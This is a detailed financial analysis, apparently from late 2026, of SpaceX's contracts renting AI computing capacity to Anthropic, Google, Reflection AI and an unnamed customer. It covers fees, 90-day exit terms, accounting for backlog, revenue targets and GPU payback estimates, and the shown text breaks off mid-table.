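| Assumption | Monthly fees ($ billion) | Twelve months ($ billion) |
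|---|---|---|
| The four fees public in September | 3.43 | 41.1 |
| Anthropic at $3.1 billion, with no further money from the July or September contracts | 4.17 | 50.0 |
| Anthropic at $3.1 billion, plus one other contract of $1.11 billion | 5.28 | 63.4 |
| Anthropic at $3.1 billion, plus both the July and September contracts | 6.40 | 76.8 |

The second row applies if Anthropic's new fee covers everything SpaceX signed in July and September. The third applies if one of the two contracts is Anthropic's and the other is another customer's, or if the two were a single arrangement with another customer. The last row applies only if neither contract is Anthropic's.

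All the rows based on Anthropic's new fee are well above $41.1 billion, so the figure that circulated in September was too low as a projection for December, provided that SpaceX delivers the capacity on time. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, whose larger commitment became public only after the figure had spread. None of the rows include the additional capacity that Google wants, because it is not yet under contract.

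Payments due on 1 December will first appear in SpaceX's fourth-quarter accounts, to be published in 2027. The September customer may still not appear in them, because American accounting rules require a company to report a customer only if it provides a tenth or more of revenue. "Customer B" appears in the third-quarter report for that reason. One month at $1.11 billion would be less than 8% of revenue in a quarter as large as the third, so a new customer would fall below the threshold. If the customer is Anthropic, the payments would instead raise Customer B's share.

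## What SpaceX, its critics and its customers say the contracts mean

SpaceX, its critics and its customers broadly agree on the size of the fees but disagree about why SpaceX has so much computing power to rent out. Its executives credit how fast it builds data centers, while critics point to weak demand for Grok. The customers have said little about SpaceX itself and say they signed the contracts because they need capacity.

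### SpaceX: building faster than anyone else

Musk, Johnsen and Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, set out the company's view on the earnings call of 4 August 2026. According to SpaceX's transcript, Musk said he believed the company was adding computing power "faster than anyone else", which he attributed to its experience with rockets. He said a rocket tends to explode unless its engineers get almost everything right, and called data centers on the ground "a trivial problem" by comparison.

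Musk said SpaceX plans to build more power and cooling than it needs. GPUs cost far more than that equipment, so buying chips without having the electricity to run them would be the more expensive mistake. SpaceX's target is 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but he expected delays to reduce that to about 15. He thought computing capacity would be nearer 10 gigawatts than 5 by then. With the power already in place, SpaceX could switch on new chips soon after Nvidia delivers them.

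Renting to competitors also fits the way SpaceX runs its rocket business, which Musk pointed out launches satellites for Starlink's competitors at the same price it charges everyone else. Shotwell treated Grok and outside customers as sharing one pool of computing power. She said SpaceX was expanding "to meet our own needs as Grok expands", as well as those of companies such as Google and Anthropic. If Grok needs the chips, SpaceX can give a customer notice and take them back.

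In the meantime the rent helps pay for xAI's work. Johnsen said the new contracts earned high margins because SpaceX was selling capacity it already had. He said SpaceX would keep investing aggressively in AI computing, among other areas, and Musk said the new capacity would benefit both Grok and Cursor. Together these statements describe a cycle in which customers pay rent, SpaceX buys more chips, and some of those chips train better versions of Grok. Musk expected Grok 5, trained partly on everything SpaceX has recorded in 25 years, to be "by far the best engineer".

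The third-quarter accounts gave this argument some support. The AI segment, which SpaceX had by then renamed "Super Intelligence", made an operating profit of $431 million, after a loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). That profit was calculated after deducting Grok's running costs. But SpaceX as a whole also spent $19.6 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter, Gerut reported, and most of that is not deducted from the quarter's operating profit because the accounts spread it over later years.

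### Analysts who share SpaceX's view

In May, analysts at PitchBook, a research company that Morningstar owns, argued in an article Morningstar published that the data centers were valuable whether or not Grok succeeded. If Grok were what set SpaceX apart, they reasoned, Anthropic would be the least likely company to rent the servers that train it. But Anthropic became the first customer, agreeing to pay $15 billion a year, almost as much as SpaceX's rockets and Starlink together earned in 2025. The analysts concluded that the machines must be worth a great deal to a company that has no use for Grok. The argument is sound, but it shows only what the machines were worth to one buyer in the spring of 2026, when capacity was scarce.

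Sean Cray of Moody's made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez in July. He said the contracts showed that SpaceX had "different pathways" to revenue from AI and did not have to rely on Grok for it. On this view, investors have evidence that the AI segment can become profitable even if Grok stays behind its competitors. Cray also expected other companies to want the capacity, since AI developers were racing to secure it.

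The most enthusiastic outside support came on 3 November from Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and data centers. They think SpaceX may now build data centers faster than anyone else in the world, including Chinese companies. They counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. One new building in Memphis took about five months to build. They reported that SpaceX had raised its own estimate for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts, roughly as much as Google built between 1999 and 2026. Based on the Anthropic and Google contracts, they also called SpaceX "the most profitable neocloud on earth".

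Knuhtsen and colleagues expect a data center at TeraFab, the chip factory Musk plans in Texas, and believe SpaceX will build it to rent to other companies. This prediction fits SpaceX's own account less well than their others, because SpaceX began by renting out capacity it was not using, and a data center built for tenants would not be spare capacity.

### The $100 billion target

Johnsen said on the August call that SpaceX was on course for an annualized run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026, "based on our expected revenue in the month of December", which implies about $8.3 billion in revenue that month. The target covers the whole company, including Starlink, rockets and Cursor, though Johnsen said cloud services would contribute the most. It is not a forecast of revenue for 2026, and S&P Global (2026) noted that SpaceX gave no formal guidance for the third quarter or the full year.

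Musk said the $100 billion target was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would reach it if it "basically did nothing". The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* contrasts this with the more careful wording of Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer. The Information compared the target with first-half revenue of only $12.5 billion. It also likened SpaceX to a young startup, because in the second quarter the company had burned twice as much cash as it brought in.

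The contracts that were public in August could not have justified Musk's remark. At their full published fees, the Anthropic, Google and Reflection contracts and the $6.7 billion signed in July come to about $3.4 billion a month. The rest of the company had earned about $2.1 billion a month in the second quarter, which brings the annual run rate to about $66 billion. Musk must have been counting on substantial growth elsewhere, or on agreements that investors had not yet seen. Anthropic's filing in October makes the second explanation plausible, because Anthropic and SpaceX had been signing and amending agreements since May.

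By the third quarter SpaceX was much closer to the target.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Monthly average ($ billion) | Twelve months at that rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 31 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 58 |
| December 2026, to meet the target | 8.3 | 8.3 | 100 |

December's revenue has to exceed the third-quarter average by about $3.5 billion. Anthropic, as "Customer B", was already paying about $1.7 billion a month, so its new fee of $3.1 billion would supply $1.4 billion of that. Google's full fee would add at most $0.9 billion, and less if Google paid much during its ramp-up. That leaves at least $1.1 billion, almost exactly the monthly fee in the contract Johnsen announced in September.

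The unnamed customer's identity also matters here. If it is a company other than Anthropic, its fee would cover most of the $1.1 billion gap, and modest growth at Starlink would cover the remainder. If Anthropic's $3.1 billion already includes both the July and the September business, the whole $1.1 billion has to come from Starlink, Cursor and SpaceX's other activities. Monthly revenue in Starlink's segment rose by about $0.3 billion between the second and third quarters, so SpaceX would probably also need substantial revenue from Cursor. A delay in delivering the computing capacity would reduce SpaceX's revenue in either case, because Anthropic owes the full fee only once SpaceX has delivered all of it.

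Johnsen said in September that he had become more confident of the target, and SpaceX appears not to have withdrawn it by early December. It was achievable, though less certain than Musk had made it sound. Investors may be unable to check whether SpaceX met it, because the company reports revenue by quarter. Unless it publishes December's revenue separately, its accounts will combine that month with two in which several customers were still paying less.

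### Critics: an AI developer that became a landlord

Critics point first to what SpaceX told investors before it sold them shares. PitchBook's analysts praised the data centers, but they also counted the terms in the prospectus and found that 47% of the language specific to any one segment was about AI. SpaceX put the total market for its products at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI. Excluding advertising on X, the AI segment brought in only about 7% of the company's revenue in 2025. The analysts wondered whether investors were buying the AI company described in the prospectus or "Starlink with a profitable infrastructure side business".

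Since then AI revenue has overtaken Starlink's, but rent accounts for most of the increase. In the third quarter Customer B alone supplied about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. The word "landlord" sums up this criticism, and Scott (2026) was already using it in June in *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord*. A Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore that month described SpaceX as trying to shore up its revenue and turn its AI business into a provider of computing power.

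Critics say SpaceX has capacity to rent because few people use its models. A pseudonymous investor, Beyond The Hype (2026), made this argument most bluntly on 20 October in *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky*. The blogger wrote that Grok was "largely a non-player", that it probably needed only a few hundred megawatts to answer its users, and that most people outside X and Musk's circle of admirers did not know what it was. On this view, a plan for more than 10 gigawatts makes sense only if other companies pay for nearly all of it.

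Musk's own remarks partly support the critics. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk had told SpaceX's engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs. Musk also warned that renting out computing power might earn more than developing new AI, and spoke of selling it "because we can't compete". He wanted his engineers to prevent this outcome, so the remark is not quite an admission of defeat, but he would be unlikely to give such a warning if Grok were clearly ahead.

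SpaceX responds that Grok is gaining users. On the August call, Shotwell said that use of Grok 4.5, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), had tripled after its release in July, and that business customers had responded very positively. But she did not give the starting level, and if it was low, Grok could still be far behind Claude or ChatGPT.

The critics add that the rental income could disappear. Customers can leave on 90 days' notice, and Beyond The Hype argued that SpaceX would probably be unable to replace them at the same prices. It expected Google to leave within "weeks or months" and Anthropic sometime in 2027. Google could hardly have left within weeks, because its contract ruled out notice before the end of December unless SpaceX had failed to deliver the GPUs. Six days after the prediction, Anthropic disclosed that it had greatly increased its commitment.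 Both customers could still leave in 2027, when they will be free to give notice.

By 30 November, Beyond The Hype (2026) was treating the race to build the best models as over for SpaceX. The blogger argued in *SpaceX Infra Build Out Heading Toward Peaker Plant Niche* that SpaceX therefore has little need to train large models of its own and is left with its rental business. A peaker plant is a power station that runs only when demand for electricity is unusually high. The comparison implies that AI companies will rent from SpaceX only when their regular suppliers run short.

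Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the same concern more cautiously in July. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the exit clause could help or hurt SpaceX. It lets SpaceX reclaim its chips if it suddenly needs them for Grok, but it also lets a customer leave when cheaper capacity appears. Tayur asked whether renting was "a one-off thing" outside SpaceX's main business or would become a permanent part of it. His question is fairer to SpaceX than the blogger's forecast because it leaves open the possibility that the company will become very good at renting out computing power.

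SpaceX's shares fell by as much as 11% after the August results. The Next Web noted that capital expenditure had risen more than sixfold in a year. By then the shares were trading below the $135 at which SpaceX had first sold them. Melissa Otto, head of research at the financial data provider Visible Alpha, told Axios that investors increasingly doubted whether AI infrastructure would earn a return in line with the cash it needed. After the October results, which showed the AI segment in profit, the shares rose nearly 4% in late trading to about $153, according to ABC News.

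### The share sale and Google's shareholding

Critics can also point to the timing of Google's contract. SpaceX signed and disclosed it on 5 June 2026, a week before its shares began trading, and a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business linked the deal to preparations for the share sale. Google was also a part-owner of SpaceX, which announced in January 2015 that Google and the fund manager Fidelity had together invested $1 billion for just under 10% of the company. Later share issues will have reduced that percentage unless the two bought more.

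A contract worth $30.4 billion with one of the world's largest technology companies was likely to help SpaceX's share price, and so its shareholders. The sums are big enough to make the suspicion reasonable. SpaceX was valued at about $1.8 trillion at the sale, so a 5% stake was worth about $90 billion, and a 5% rise in the share price would add about $4.5 billion to it. Google's fees for the six months before it could leave come to about $5.5 billion. A large shareholder could therefore recover much of the minimum cost of such a contract through its shares, and would also have the use of the GPUs.

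This shows a possible motive, but it is not evidence that Google acted on it. The disclosure date proves little, because a company about to sell shares has to tell investors about a contract this large. The signing date is more suggestive, because SpaceX, like any company in its position, had a reason to finish the negotiations before the sale.

A Google spokesperson called the contract "a short-term, timely agreement" to meet higher-than-expected demand for Gemini Enterprise. Google Cloud's backlog supports this explanation. It had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion, The Edge Singapore reported, so Google had already promised its customers a great deal of computing. The full SpaceX contract is worth less than 7% of that backlog.

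A later claim by Musk also supports the commercial explanation. On 28 November, more than five months after the share sale, he wrote on X that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He was replying to a user who had compared Google with Anthropic as customers. Google had not confirmed this when Popa reported it the next day, and Bloomberg had sent its request for comment outside business hours. If Musk is right, Google needs the GPUs themselves. The shareholding may still have made it easier for the two companies to agree in June.

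Such ties are common in the industry. Axios observed in June that the biggest AI companies increasingly invest in one another as well as buy from and sell to one another. Its example was Nvidia's $800 million investment in Reflection, enough to cover a little over five months of Reflection's rent to SpaceX.

### Customers: buying time in a shortage

Google's June statement used the phrase that best describes the customers' view, "bridge capacity". The rent may be high, but without the extra capacity, a company with more orders than its GPUs can handle would have to turn away business that could last for years. TechRepublic's *Google-SpaceX $30B Compute Deal Raises Cloud Buyer Questions* (2026) pointed out that Google had tied the capacity to one product, Gemini Enterprise, and had not said whether other customers of its cloud service would get more GPUs. Gemini Enterprise is a platform for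 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and each step takes more computing power.

Anthropic said it wanted the GPUs for Claude's subscribers. That explains why it needed capacity but does little to explain why it chose a competitor as the supplier.

Anthropic already rented computing power from another competitor, Google, which develops the Gemini models. By July it was also in talks to rent from Meta, another AI developer, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, according to a Reuters report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited. Few companies own hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and most of those that do are building their own models. A developer that refused to rent from competitors would therefore have to grow more slowly. That would probably hurt it more than paying rent to SpaceX, especially if it expected to use the rented capacity to win more users than Grok.

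Musk speaks of Anthropic with respect, and on the August call he described Claude 4.5 as "a shock to the system" and one of the milestones of AI. Under the arrangement, SpaceX earns money from a company whose model it has yet to match, and Anthropic gets GPUs sooner than it could install its own.

Reflection has a more basic need for computing power than Google, because it still has to build its models. Google is renting capacity while it waits for its own data centers, but Reflection has no comparable data centers to wait for.

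The customers' explanation partly supports both SpaceX and its critics. If companies as large as Google cannot build fast enough, speed of construction is worth paying for, as Musk maintains. But Google called its agreement "short-term" when it signed, and a customer that rents to cover a shortage has good reason to leave once it has enough GPUs of its own. Anthropic's behavior so far fits the same pattern, since it has agreed to pay much more each month while keeping the right to leave on short notice.

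The three sides disagree on four questions. SpaceX's executives treat the fees as dependable income, while the critics ask how much of the money the customers are obliged to pay. Johnsen expects new computing equipment to pay for itself within a year, which investors such as those Otto described find hard to believe. Another dispute is whether renting out computing power finances Grok or takes away the power it needs to catch up. The last question is how long Google, Anthropic and other AI companies will need to rent. That depends more on the customers' own construction plans than on SpaceX's decisions.

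## How firmly the income is committed

At the Goldman Sachs conference in September, Johnsen described almost all of SpaceX's computing contracts as "roughly six-month commits", counting the initial period and the 90 days' notice together. The $41.1 billion total assumes that all four customers pay their full fees for a year.

After the initial period, customers are committed only for the three-month notice period. If all four were free to give notice and did so on the same day, they would owe SpaceX about $10.3 billion, based on September's published rates of $3.43 billion a month in total. That is a quarter of the yearly total, and the share would stay the same if fees rose, because the notice period doesn't change.

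The gap is wider when measured against the contracts' full values. If Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI had all stayed to the end dates SpaceX first disclosed, they would have paid roughly $80 billion. Three months of their fees come to $7 billion, less than a tenth of that. This comparison excludes the unnamed customer because its contract has no public end date.

### What customers owed in December 2026

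At the start of December, most of the contracts were still in their initial periods, so customers were committed to paying more than three months of fees. The table shows the minimum each would pay from 1 December if it left as early as its contract allows. It uses Anthropic's new fee of $3.1 billion a month and assumes the unnamed customer has SpaceX's usual exit terms.

| Customer | Earliest end of contract | Minimum fees from 1 December ($ billion) |
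|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early April to end of May 2027, depending on the agreement | 12.4–18.6 |
| Google | Start of April 2027 | 3.7 |
| Reflection AI | Start of March 2027 | 0.45 |
| Unnamed customer, if it is not Anthropic | End of May 2027 | 6.7 |

The range for Anthropic is wide because the split of the $3.1 billion between the agreements that can end in April and those that can end in May is not public. Customers owed SpaceX a total of roughly $17 billion to $23 billion if the unnamed customer is Anthropic, and $23 billion to $29 billion if it is another company. The business SpaceX signed in July could add about $4.5 billion if it also came from a company other than Anthropic. These figures assume that SpaceX delivers the promised capacity on time.

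This is much more than outsiders could count on in June. Cape Fear Advisors calculated then that the Anthropic and Google contracts, with a combined headline value of about $75 billion, committed the two customers to $9 billion at most. The newsletter counted three months for Anthropic because it assumed the 90 days ran from signing. But SpaceX added an initial three months to its description of the contract on 3 June, which made Anthropic's minimum closer to six months.

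Cape Fear Advisors also noticed that the ramp-up months, which were the most firmly committed, were the ones with no published price. The second-quarter accounts have since narrowed the range of possible prices. Even if Anthropic paid all of the $1.6 billion that SpaceX earned from the new agreements in that quarter, it paid only about two-thirds of the $2.5 billion that two months at the full price would have cost.

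### What the accounts count

SpaceX (2026) did not show in its second-quarter earnings release how it calculated the $14.1 billion of contracted sales, but counting only the contracts' minimum periods gives a total close to that.

| Fees before the customer could leave | Calculation | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May and June 2026 | Second-quarter revenue | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, July to October 2026 | 4 × 1.25 | 5.0 |
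| Google, October 2026 to March 2027 | 6 × 0.92 | 5.5 |
| Reflection AI, July to December 2026 | 6 × 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 13.0 |

Google's reduced fees between June and September could plausibly account for the missing $1.1 billion. So SpaceX was almost certainly counting only the months that customers could not cancel, not the full contract terms to 2029.

American accounting rules lead to the same result. Under the revenue standard, a contract lasts only as long as both sides have enforceable rights. If a customer can leave without paying a substantial penalty, the company accounts for the contract as ending when the notice period would run out, whatever its stated end date. A three-year contract with a 90-day exit is therefore treated as a short contract that is extended for as long as neither side ends it. Anthropic's commitment of up to $120.5 billion and the much smaller sum SpaceX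 could record for it can both be correct.

The standard also requires companies to disclose their "remaining performance obligations", the formal name for backlog, according to *Chapter 15 — Disclosure* in the accounting firm Deloitte's guide to the rules. If the company-wide backlog of $47.5 billion at the end of June included the cloud services agreements, they made up only about $12.5 billion of it, which is the $14.1 billion less the revenue already earned. But the rules let a company leave out contracts expected to last a year or less, and on the accountants' reading these agreements could qualify. In either case, it would be wrong to treat the whole $47.5 billion as income from AI customers.

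By the time SpaceX reported on the third quarter, the $14.1 billion backlog was badly out of date. At the published fees, the company had earned $6 billion to $7 billion of it by 30 September. It had also signed the July and September deals, and Anthropic was enlarging its agreements. Six-month commitments run out quickly, so SpaceX has to keep replacing them to maintain the backlog. A large backlog shows that customers have recently signed or extended contracts, but it is little guide to income a year later.

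### What SpaceX has to pay regardless

The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous research site that analysed SpaceX's second-quarter filing, concluded that the AI segment "rests on cloud contracts either party may terminate on 90 days' notice", while SpaceX cannot cancel the capital commitments that pay for the segment. In that quarter SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment and buildings, which was 86% of its capital expenditure and more than the $14.1 billion its new customers had committed to pay in total.

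The comparison is a little harsh, because the equipment will still work after the first six months and SpaceX also uses some of it for Grok. But it does show that SpaceX carries the risk. If a customer leaves, SpaceX still has to pay for the chips and the power plant and find another use for them.

SpaceX may not be bound to all of its planned spending. Musk said in August that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively with Nvidia's chips, and that its "understanding" with Nvidia was that it would receive a very significant share of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. That understanding may not oblige SpaceX to buy the chips. His target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling is made up of separate projects, and SpaceX could presumably slow or drop any it had not yet signed contracts for.

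In June SpaceX took on a firm debt by selling $25 billion of bonds, which it must repay between 2031 and 2056. At an average rate of 5.855%, the interest is about $1.5 billion a year. Much of the money replaced a short-term loan that SpaceX had taken out in March to refinance debts it inherited with xAI. Analysts expect SpaceX's total debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to forecasts compiled by Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha and cited by Gerut. Even if neither customer leaves early, Google's contract ends in June 2029 and Reflection's in December 2029.

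In May, before the share sale, Cape Fear Advisors added up the commitments in the prospectus and estimated a cash gap of $235 billion through 2030. The estimate covered the whole company, including TeraFab, and the newsletter has since acknowledged that the underlying figures have changed. The newsletter also questioned a valuation by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who valued SpaceX's shares at $1.25 trillion to $1.35 trillion and put its probability of failure at zero. SpaceX was more guarded in the prospectus, describing its cash as sufficient for "at least the next twelve months" and its later funding as dependent on continued access to the capital markets.

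The estimate of zero was too low. Even so, a sudden loss of customers would not leave SpaceX short of money straight away. The share sale raised $85.7 billion after costs, including the extra shares the banks had an option to sell. At the end of June the company held $100 billion in cash and securities, which would have paid for about five quarters of capital expenditure at the third quarter's rate. The more immediate danger is that SpaceX builds for customers who then leave, and earns far less from the equipment than it planned.

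### Dependence on Anthropic

The danger is greater because so much of the income comes from one customer, Anthropic. It provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and its December fee should be about 37% of what SpaceX needs that month to meet its run-rate target. Anthropic's share of the income from computing contracts rises from 36% at the fees published in September to between 59% and 74% at the new fees, depending on whether the unnamed customer is a separate company. The share would be somewhat lower if the July contract also belongs to someone else.

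The amendments lengthened Anthropic's minimum period and increased the sum it must pay, which makes SpaceX's income safer for the next few months. But SpaceX would now lose much more if Anthropic left in the spring.

SpaceX's reason for not filing the Anthropic agreements is that they belong to its ordinary course of business. Under the rule the SEC staff cited in May, that exception does not apply if the business is "substantially dependent" on the contract. Cape Fear Advisors thought SpaceX plainly was, since $15 billion a year from one customer was not far below its entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The argument for filing is now stronger, because Anthropic's yearly fee will be about twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

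The distinction affects how soon investors would learn that a customer was leaving. American companies must report the end of a major contract, or a major change to one, within four business days, but again only if the contract falls outside the ordinary course of business. Cape Fear Advisors predicted in July that any important change to the Anthropic or Google contracts would show up in a SpaceX filing. That has not happened so far. The amended terms became public through Anthropic's registration statement instead. If SpaceX keeps to its view of the rules, a customer's notice could stay private until the next quarterly report, unless the customer announced it.

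### What SpaceX gains from short contracts

SpaceX says it wanted the short terms. In his post of 28 May, Musk wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". According to him, the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and he had said that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce. On this account, a long contract would have been riskier for SpaceX, because it would have fixed the price for three years in the spring of 2026, when the company had just entered the business, and prevented it from taking the machines back for Grok.

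Prices since then support this argument. In June, Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic had agreed to a month earlier, though part of the difference must be due to newer chips. If SpaceX could charge Google's rate for the 325,000 GPUs in Anthropic's original agreements, the monthly fee would rise from $1.25 billion to $2.7 billion. Even half of that increase would add more than $700 million a month. The 90-day notice period lets SpaceX ask for a higher price before the contract ends in 2029.

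Musk expects the shortage to get worse. When an analyst asked on the August call whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices, he answered mainly that the supply of memory chips, which he considers the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. Prices must therefore rise, he argued. His figures are rough and he has an obvious interest in them, but Johnsen's remark that each new agreement came on better terms than the last is consistent with his argument.

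However, the customers have the same right, and they can use it when prices fall. If new data centers or better chips brought the market price of computing power down by 30%, Google, Anthropic and the others could give notice, or threaten to, and ask for the market price. If all four got the reduction, the $41.1 billion would fall to less than $29 billion a year without any customer leaving. Long fixed-price contracts would have protected SpaceX from this.

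After the initial period, SpaceX in effect receives the market price with a delay of about three months. It benefits from a shortage of computing power and suffers from a glut, which would affect all its customers at once. Whether the short terms are a good bargain for SpaceX depends on which comes first. Even if Musk is right that the short terms were his idea, they would make the income less secure.

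Musk's post did not mention that the initial periods bind SpaceX as well as its customers, so it cannot take capacity back during them. SpaceX extended these periods for Anthropic into 2027 and cannot reclaim those GPUs until at least April of that year, even if xAI needs them to train Grok 5. It apparently thought the larger fees were worth the loss of flexibility.

### How other suppliers do it

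The neocloud CoreWeave relied on longer commitments. In the prospectus for its March 2025 share sale, it reported an average contract length of about four years, weighted by contract size. Nearly all its revenue came from customers who had to pay whether or not they used the GPUs. SpaceX's customers also pay a fixed fee regardless of use, so the main difference is how long they have to keep paying. At Google's $920 million a month, a four-year contract would commit the customer to $44 billion, compared with about $5.5 billion under the minimum term Google signed.

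A contract like that can support a loan, because the lender knows roughly what the customer will pay and for how long. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily on this basis. SpaceX's rental contracts would be weak security by comparison, and its lenders rely on the whole company, including Starlink. That makes SpaceX less dependent on any one contract than a neocloud would be, but it also means Starlink's profits support the AI segment's data centers.

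Dependence on a single customer is common in the industry. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, much more than Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue. CoreWeave had long contracts to offset the risk of relying on one customer.

Anthropic signs long contracts with other suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found one in a filing by TeraWulf, a data center developer that has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts for twenty years, with delivery from late 2027. The lease must mainly cover the site, the building and the power, since no GPU stays useful for that long. But it shows that Anthropic will make a very long commitment when it plans to keep a site as part of its permanent supply. The short terms at SpaceX could mean that Musk insisted on them, as he says, or that Anthropic regards Colossus as temporary. Both may be true, since each company had its own reason to want the option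 to leave.

### The dates that matter in 2027

As of early December 2026, neither SpaceX nor any customer is known to have given notice. This is limited evidence that the customers want to stay, because only Reflection, of the three named customers, was free to leave. The strongest evidence so far is that Anthropic chose to extend its minimum periods and pay more, when the June terms would have let it begin leaving in August.

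It is harder to tell whether SpaceX has raised its prices, because the number of GPUs Anthropic will receive is not public. Anthropic's monthly fee is two and a half times the original, but the full fee depends on SpaceX delivering all the new capacity, so most of the increase probably pays for more machines.

Google gains the right to give notice on 1 January 2027, and Anthropic gains it under some of its agreements that month. Notices given at the first opportunity would take effect in early April, shortly after the six months of business that SpaceX signed in July are due to end. The unnamed customer should be able to give notice from 1 March, and the last of Anthropic's initial periods also ends that month. From then on, none of the four customers would owe more than three months of fees unless they had signed new terms. Anthropic also expects to have an alternative in the first half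 of the year, when its first gigawatt of capacity with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, is due.

SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2027 will still include payments from Google and Anthropic, since neither can end its contract before April. The second-quarter accounts, due in the summer, will be the first to cover months in which both companies could have ended their contracts.

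## Whether the rents repay the cost of the data centers

The short commitments would matter less if the equipment paid for itself before customers could leave. Johnsen said on the August call that SpaceX was getting "a less than one year payback" on new computing capacity. He said the money came back so fast that spending on AI equipment was almost like cost of goods sold, which is what a company spends directly on the things it sells. He contrasted this with launch sites, which SpaceX builds to use for decades.

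Johnsen did not say how he calculated the payback. He may have compared the cost of the data centers with the customers' fees, or with what remains of the fees after electricity, staff and interest. His emphasis on how quickly capital turned "into revenue" suggests that he used the fees themselves, which gives a shorter payback. He also did not say whether the cost included the buildings and power plant or only the machines inside.

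### What a GPU earns

Google's fee of $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs comes to $8,360 per GPU per month, or about $11.50 an hour. Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs comes to $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.27 an hour. *Google Owns the World's Third-Largest Cloud* (Okafor, 2026) puts Anthropic's monthly price at $5,682 per GPU, but that figure is based only on the GPUs at Colossus.

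Okafor also gives market prices for comparison, using Amazon's cloud prices for Nvidia's H100 GPU in June 2026. Customers who reserve a GPU for a year pay less than on-demand customers, who can stop at any time.

| | Per GPU, per month | Per GPU, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract with SpaceX | $8,360 | $11.50 |
| Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX | $3,850 | $5.27 |
| Amazon, H100 on demand | About $8,850 | About $12.10 |
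| Amazon, H100 reserved for a year | $3,500–5,300 | $4.80–7.30 |

The on-demand figure is probably too high. It matches what Amazon charged before June 2025, when it announced cuts of up to 45% on its Nvidia machines. A 45% cut would lower the figure to about $5,000. The reserved prices are a better comparison because a customer who rents 100,000 GPUs for six months or more would not pay the on-demand rate.

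Anthropic's price is near the bottom of the range for reserved GPUs, which is reasonable for a very large order that included many older chips. Google's price is well above the top. SpaceX has not disclosed which GPUs Google gets, but they are probably newer and faster than the H100, which would explain some of the difference. The rest looks like the premium for immediate capacity that Cray of Moody's described. Both fees also cover processors, storage and networking, so the customers pay somewhat less than these figures for the GPUs alone.

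### What a GPU costs, and the $2.7 million per megawatt

The lowest published cost is $2.7 million per megawatt, for the first two clusters at Colossus II. PitchBook's analysts saw this figure in a draft of the prospectus, and SpaceX removed it before publishing the document, according to Morningstar. The analysts compared this cost with Anthropic's fee and concluded that SpaceX would recover its investment in under a month.

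The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. The analysts called it a roughly fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt. That is a normal price for a data center's building, power supply and cooling, without computers. Cape Fear Advisors' estimate of the power Google's GPUs draw implies that a megawatt runs about 550 of them, so $2.7 million would come to less than $5,000 per GPU.

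SpaceX's accounts support the same conclusion. The Primer Desk found in the second-quarter filing that SpaceX had paid $34.8 billion for the servers and networking equipment it owned at the end of June. With 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate capacity on that date, that is about $25 million per megawatt, nine times the figure in the draft. This estimate is rough because the $34.8 billion includes servers that run X and other parts of the company, but those can't explain a ninefold difference. SpaceX also lists data center infrastructure separately from servers, so it would be easy to take the cost of the infrastructure from its books without the cost of the servers.

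The analysts' arithmetic has a smaller problem. If repayment takes 2.2 months at double the disclosed cost, it takes 1.1 months at the disclosed cost, not under a month. Their 2.2-month figure also implies that they assumed a site of about 510 megawatts, which is plausible for 325,000 GPUs.

Servers, including their chips, add $25 million per megawatt to the $2.7 million, bringing the total to about $27.5 million. At that rate, building and equipping 500 megawatts would cost $13.8 billion, which Anthropic's original fee would repay in 11 months.

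For a contract like Google's, the same $27.5 million per megawatt comes to about $50,000 per GPU. This is a low estimate for new capacity, because the average includes machines xAI bought in 2024 and 2025. SpaceX's AI segment spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Okafor, and $15.8 billion in the second, while nameplate capacity grew by 0.6 gigawatts. That gives a higher estimate of $39 million per megawatt, or about $70,000 per GPU. This may be too high, because some of the money bought equipment that SpaceX had not yet switched on.

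### The payback calculation

Before running costs, the fees would repay the price of one of Google's GPUs in six months at the lower cost and in a little over eight at the higher. SpaceX does not publish the running costs of its rental business, so the table below assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cooling and other losses add 30% to the power each GPU draws, and that staff, repairs and insurance cost 5% of the purchase price per year. It uses an interest rate of 5.855%, the average on the bonds SpaceX sold in June.

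| | Google, lower cost | Google, higher cost | Anthropic, original terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per GPU | $50,000 | $70,000 | $42,000 |
| Monthly fee | $8,360 | $8,360 | $3,850 |
| Electricity | $170 | $170 | $150 |
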